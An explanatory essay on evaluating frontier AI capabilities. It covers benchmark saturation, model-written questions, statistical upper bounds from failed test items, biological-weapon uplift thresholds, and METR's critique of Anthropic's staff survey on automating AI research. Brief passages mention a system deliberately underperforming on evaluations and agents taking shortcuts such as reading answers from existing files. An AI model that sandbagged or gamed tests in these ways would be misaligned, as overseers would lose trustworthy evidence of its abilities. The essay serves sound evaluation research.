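Another approach is to draw difficult tasks from existing work. MirrorCode, which Adamczewski built at Epoch AI with METR, gives an AI system the documentation of a program and a copy it can run but not read. The system has to write a new program that behaves identically. Designers can make the task harder by choosing a larger program, from ten lines of code to the tens of millions in an operating system. The original program's outputs show what the new program should produce.

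When the podcast was recorded, the best systems could already recreate a text converter with about 16,000 lines of code. Adamczewski guessed that this would take an experienced engineer several weeks. The systems had made progress on programs of about 100,000 lines but had not finished them. Many of the tasks he created early in the project were saturated before release. The largest programs would still take a person far longer than any task in METR's suite. But a perfect score only means matching software that people have written, whether alone or in teams.

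Marro, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension*, go further and have AI models write the questions. The procedure works as follows:

1. A model writes a mathematics question and its own answer. The other models try to find an error in the answer or a flaw in the question, and a single confirmed objection removes the question.
2. Each of the other models answers the question, and the author either accepts an answer or points to a specific mistake.
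3. Other models judge the objection. If they disagree, people decide that narrow point without having to check the whole solution.

An answer counts as correct if nobody has shown it to be wrong. The probability that a model answers successfully is 1/(1 + e^(−(β − α − δ))), where β is the model's strength at answering, α is the question author's strength at setting difficult questions, and δ is an adjustment for the particular question. If β equals α + δ, the probability is 50%, and if β is one unit higher, it is 73%. The resulting ranking of eight models correlated well with conventional tests and stayed consistent when weaker models replaced the human judges.

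This method can renew its questions as models improve, but the model that writes a question must be able to answer it, so the hardest question can't be far beyond what the best participating model can answer. An error will also pass if none of the other models can recognise it, and a question may survive because all the models share the same misunderstanding. Marro and colleagues acknowledge that surviving criticism doesn't prove an answer right. The ratings are also relative, so measuring progress over several years requires keeping some older models in the pool.

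### After the top score

Burnham considers saturation less alarming than it looks. Even if models solve a test completely on the day of its release, people learn that AI can do those tasks. He thinks GPQA, built in late 2023, still had headroom when models that reason at length arrived, and was saturated only in the winter of 2025. To avoid spending six months on a test that proves too easy, he recommends trying a few sample tasks on current models first.

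Saturation can also be a reason to keep using a test for other measurements. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) did this with CORE-Bench Hard, in which an AI agent must reproduce a scientific paper's results from its code and data. Once agents were scoring near the top, the researchers examined records of the agents' actions and found errors in 15 tasks and shortcuts in 20, such as answers that an agent could read from existing files without running the code. Weaker agents had seldom got far enough to expose these faults. FrontierMath's errors likewise came to light only when models were strong enough to help find them.

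The corrected version has 39 tasks, and accuracy on it is also saturated. One agent scored 100% and several scored 97.4%. GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4 at its high setting both scored 97.4%, but GPT-5.3-Codex cost about 60% less. A test of cost has headroom even when every answer is right, although a cheaper agent can't necessarily solve harder problems.

The harness made a large difference to scores. GPT-5.4 at its medium setting scored 94.9% in OpenAI's own harness but 51.3% in CORE-Agent, where Claude Opus 4.6 scored 100%. A model could also get the same score in two harnesses while failing different tasks. Opus 4.5 scored 82.1% in each of two harnesses, but its results differed on 12 of the 39 tasks.

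Nadgir and colleagues also ran five agents five more times each and asked them how confident they were. The agents passed 93% of the time, but their stated confidence averaged only 32% and was no better than guessing at separating right answers from wrong ones. Accuracy alone doesn't help users decide which results to check.

Finally, five of the researchers reproduced results from 20 papers, sometimes alone and sometimes with an AI agent. Working alone took 2.11 times as long. The true difference is probably larger, because five of the 25 solo sessions hit the three-hour limit and none of the assisted ones did. The experiment was small, the participants were authors of the study, and no one independently checked that the reproduced results were correct.

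## What a low score can and cannot establish

A high score shows that an AI system can do something, but safety policies usually need evidence that a system can't yet do something dangerous. According to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, some developers name the dangerous capabilities in advance and treat them as intolerable without sufficient safeguards. One example is helping people with only basic technical training to make biological weapons.

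Other proposals would stop development at a capability threshold. In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested that developers adopt common limits on measured capability. Kaplan (2026) explains in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that a developer would not cross a limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. Either kind of policy needs a way to tell that a system is still below the threshold.

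### Five premises

A low score on a hard test supports that conclusion only if five things are true:

1. The test covers the capability in question.
2. A good enough system could solve the items.
3. The testers got the best performance out of the system, a task that evaluators call elicitation.
4. The system's budget matched what real users would spend.
5. The system was trying.

If each premise had a 90% chance of being true, independently of the others, all five would be true only 59% of the time.

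A model could fail all 50 problems in FrontierMath: Open Problems and still be able to prove a famous theorem, because the collection can't include questions that ask for a proof. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Levent Alpöge obtained with internal Claude models in November would not have counted. Some of the 50 problems may also be impossible, and failing those is no evidence of weakness.

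A capable system can score zero because of poor elicitation. Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0.0% to 97.1% on one ARC-AGI-3 variant when it ran in a tailored harness. The zero was accurate for the model on its own, but it would have badly misled anyone who wanted to know what people could do with it. Testers also can't try harnesses that haven't been written yet.

The budget can also hide ability. Epoch AI did not count GPT-6 Astra's first disproof of Erdős problem 1 because it went $105 over the limit, but a user who badly wanted the answer would have paid the extra. Finally, a system might deliberately underperform. Evaluators can check for this only imperfectly, for instance by having an AI model review the system's written reasoning, as METR's *Progress Report* (2025) describes for GPT-5.

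### Zero out of sixty-eight

Even if all five premises are true, a system that scores zero may still have some ability. If a system solves each item independently with probability p, it fails all n items with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which this probability falls to 0.05. Since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and that of 1 − p is about −p when p is small, the bound is roughly 3/n.

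| Items, all failed | Highest success rate still plausible |
|---|---|
| 30 | 10% |
| 50 | 6% |
| 68 | 4.4% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

Four of the five models in the first run of FrontierMath Erdős scored 0 out of 68, so each could have a true success rate of up to 4.4% on conjectures like these. On a list of about 4,000 problems, as long as the one OpenAI gave its internal model, that rate would produce about 175 solutions.

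Unsolvable items weaken the bound. If a system fails all 50 of the Open Problems, the simple upper bound on its success rate is 6%. But Epoch AI thinks as many as 40% of them could be unsolvable in the required form. In that case only 30 of the failures count, and the system's success rate on the solvable problems could be as high as 10%.

Related items have a similar effect. A model that lacks one key idea may fail all seven Sidon-set conjectures for the same reason. If the 68 conjectures provided only as much evidence as 40 unrelated ones, the bound would rise to 7.5%. Repeated attempts don't solve this problem. Astra's 172 failures on 56 other conjectures count as only 56 items, so it might be able to solve about 5% of such conjectures in three attempts each.

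A success rate of 1% can matter a great deal when attempts are cheap and successes are easy to recognise. The chance of at least one success is 63% in 100 independent attempts and 95% in 300. The budget in the main OEIS Open run was $50 an attempt, and at that rate 300 attempts cost $15,000. For example, someone using a model to break into a computer system can see whether each attempt works. A low rate is less useful when people have to judge the results. If a model writes 300 proofs and three are correct, specialists would need 450 days to check them all at a day and a half per proof.

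Testers need to see no successes on about 300 suitable items to rule out a success rate of 1%. Ruling out 0.1% takes 3,000 items, more than four times the number of unsolved problems on Bloom's website.

### One success and many failures

A system can solve a problem if some combination of harness, budget and luck will produce a solution, so one solution is enough to prove that it can. Astra proved the Erdős–Sós conjecture in only one of three attempts, but that proof took it beyond the human record on that problem. Failed attempts can't prove that a system is unable to solve a problem, because testers can try only a few of the possible combinations.

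Failures are also evidence only about the system that took the test. Astra's score of two out of 68 puts an upper bound of about 9% on its success rate, but within two months 25% of the conjectures had been settled, partly by an internal OpenAI model. The bound may well have been correct for Astra under the test's conditions, but it was a poor guide to what AI could do that autumn.

A success also doesn't show how often the system would succeed on similar problems, or whether it is equally strong in other fields. Biologists would learn little about a model's laboratory skills from either its proof of the Erdős–Sós conjecture or its failure to prove the other conjectures.

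### When an upper bound is still reasonable

Hard tests can support an upper bound when other evidence agrees. New models usually resemble their predecessors, so evaluators have some idea what to expect. METR (2026) relied partly on this continuity when it assessed Claude Mythos 5 in June. It ran the model on 38 of its hardest software tasks, but they were not hard enough to establish an upper bound. The results were still consistent with the trend, and a small amount of information from Anthropic supported that reading. METR concluded that the model was probably unable to fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks.

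METR also observed that Mythos 5 sometimes misread subtle instructions and that it chose poor measures of success on an open-ended research task. These failures are more informative than a low score alone because they suggest why the model would struggle with longer projects.

Using many tests limits the damage from one bad test. For Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) relied mainly on information from Anthropic, which included scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and an interview. If one benchmark had a faulty answer key, its score would probably stand out against the other 211. Comparing scores would be less help in finding a weakness that all the benchmarks shared, such as a harness that lowered the model's scores.

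Trends can change, however. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) reports strong evidence of acceleration on three of four capability measures, driven by models that reason at length. A forecaster who starts from a time horizon of 12 hours would predict 39 hours after a year if the horizon doubles every seven months, but 121 hours if it doubles every 3.6 months.

Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no measure of AI capability has equal steps like those of the Celsius scale. A new model that scores only slightly higher than the last one might therefore be much more capable, which weakens the argument from continuity.

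Safety margins allow for some of this uncertainty. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) describes a trial in which participants had two days to draft a plan for acquiring biological weapons. The control group, which worked without Claude, scored 25%. Anthropic had set its threshold at 2.8 times the control group's score.

| Model that participants could use | Score | Multiple of the control score | Multiple at the top of the range |
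|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 42% ± 11 points | 1.70 | 2.1 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 63% ± 13 points | 2.53 | 3.0 |

When a model scores just below the threshold for a dangerous capability, there is good reason to act as though it had reached it. Opus 4's result was below the threshold, but the top of its range was above it, even before allowing for uncertainty in the control group's score. Anthropic applied stricter safeguards to Opus 4 because it was no longer comfortable ruling out the need for them. It was comfortable doing so for Sonnet 4, whose whole range was below the threshold.

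A margin also has to cover progress between assessments. Anthropic expects to publish a risk report every three to six months. If time horizons double every 3.6 months, they grow about 3.2-fold in six months. The upper end of METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.6 was 66 hours, so covering both the uncertainty and six months of progress would require a threshold above about 210 hours. No task in METR's suite at the time was longer than 30 hours. Upper bounds are therefore most reliable when a model is far below a dangerous level and the bound is least needed.

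### Sixteen members of staff

In February 2026 Anthropic had to judge whether Opus 4.6 could automate AI research. Most of its automated tests were saturated and, according to the system card quoted in *The Memo* (2026), "no longer provide useful evidence" for ruling out that level of ability. Another suite used scaled-down versions of Anthropic's own research projects. Its designer had set a rule-out threshold of 0.6 by judgment, and a model that scored below it was presumably not equivalent to an entry-level researcher. Opus 4.6 scored 0.613, slightly above the threshold.

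Anthropic nevertheless rated the risk of catastrophe from automated research very low. It reasoned that the danger would come from a model that could do nearly all research work. It used AI research as an early indicator for other fields because it understood that field best. If Opus 4.6 couldn't replace even an entry-level researcher, it was far from automating all of Anthropic's research.

Anthropic asked 16 of its technical staff whether the model, with three months of improvements to the surrounding software, had a better than even chance of becoming a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher. It reported that none of them thought so. Staff said that the model couldn't manage ambiguous week-long tasks by itself and lacked the knowledge of the organisation needed to set priorities. Anthropic also estimated, with low confidence, that AI progress had been fairly steady over the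 previous year.

In its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, published in May, METR agreed that the risk was very low but found Anthropic's evidence inadequate because the judgment rested mainly on the survey.

The most serious problem was that the lowest available answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". Sixteen people who each saw a 45% chance would have given the same answer as sixteen who saw none, and a 45% chance is worrying when the capability might lead to catastrophe.

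Five of the 16 had initially chosen a higher answer. Anthropic contacted them and said that each had either been thinking of a different or easier threshold or become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. One of the five never directly gave the lower answer, and METR expected Anthropic to correct its account of the result. METR saw no sign that Anthropic had put strong pressure on the five. But because Anthropic followed up only with people who gave worrying answers, it could correct overestimates of the model but not underestimates.

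The wording may have influenced answers too. The survey's introduction described it as one of Anthropic's main inputs on whether to rule the threshold in or out, and one table of questions covered abilities "that we don't expect to see". METR doubted that staff could accurately judge AI's effect on their own work, because its trials of AI tools for software developers had shown that such impressions can be unreliable.

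METR's objection to the reasoning would apply even to a perfect survey. AI could speed up research dramatically without replacing researchers completely, for example by running all the experiments while people chose the direction. There is some reason to take this seriously, since the median survey respondent estimated that Opus 4.6 had raised their productivity by 100%.

Staff who use a model every day can notice weaknesses that no test item was designed to find. Anthropic's survey was useful for describing those weaknesses but much less useful for concluding that the model was unlikely to have a dangerous ability.

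METR agreed with the conclusion because of other evidence. Its own evaluations suggested that Opus 4.6 could not automate research, and nobody had credibly reported it doing so during months of public use. Evidence from public use is available only after a model's release, so it can't help a developer decide whether to release the model.

### Replacing the missing bound

METR recommended that future surveys include more people, use neutral wording and let respondents give any percentage, or at least choose an option such as "less than 1%". It also suggested tracking quantities that may change before test scores do, including spending on AI research and the efficiency of training algorithms. These changes would make a survey more informative, but a larger group of employees could still all overlook the same thing.

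Anthropic's current policy also includes a threshold that is met when AI has plausibly helped to double the overall pace of progress. According to the investment platform Webull, Anthropic said in its August 2026 risk report that research was not yet moving twice as fast as it would without AI, but that it was less confident in this assessment because its task-based tests were saturating.

METR had access to a private version of that report. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), it agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models Anthropic had in July was low, but considered it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that METR used the private report's figures to calculate that progress had sped up by a factor of 1.97. The data are too uncertain to reliably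 distinguish 1.97 from 2. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking that Anthropic had not crossed the threshold by July.

On 10 November, in a filing for its stock-market listing, Anthropic said it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones. Zinner points out that forecasts are useful here because benchmark trends lag behind the research that produces them. But Anthropic has not published enough of its forecasts for outsiders to assess its decision properly. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, had already concluded from METR's public evidence that Anthropic had met the threshold.

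Giving outside evaluators access to confidential data is a partial answer. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic let METR see extensive private information. It then removed from the published version most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could speed up other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and say where the removals affected them. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgment, though that is better than trusting the developer's alone.

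Anthropic has since said that it will embed evaluators from several organisations, with access comparable to that of its own risk teams. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* also proposes publishing how much AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee AI agents, and how developers divide their computing power. These figures could give warning of rapid progress even when no test is hard enough to measure it.

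Pachocki's proposed limits would rely partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Loss can keep improving past human performance, so it avoids the usual problem of headroom. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, considers loss an excellent research tool and has published Anthropic's own figures, but he warns that limits based on it would have drawbacks. Pretraining loss doesn't measure the effect of the later training that teaches models to write code and solve scientific problems, so a developer could stay within a limit on loss while making its models much better at dangerous tasks.
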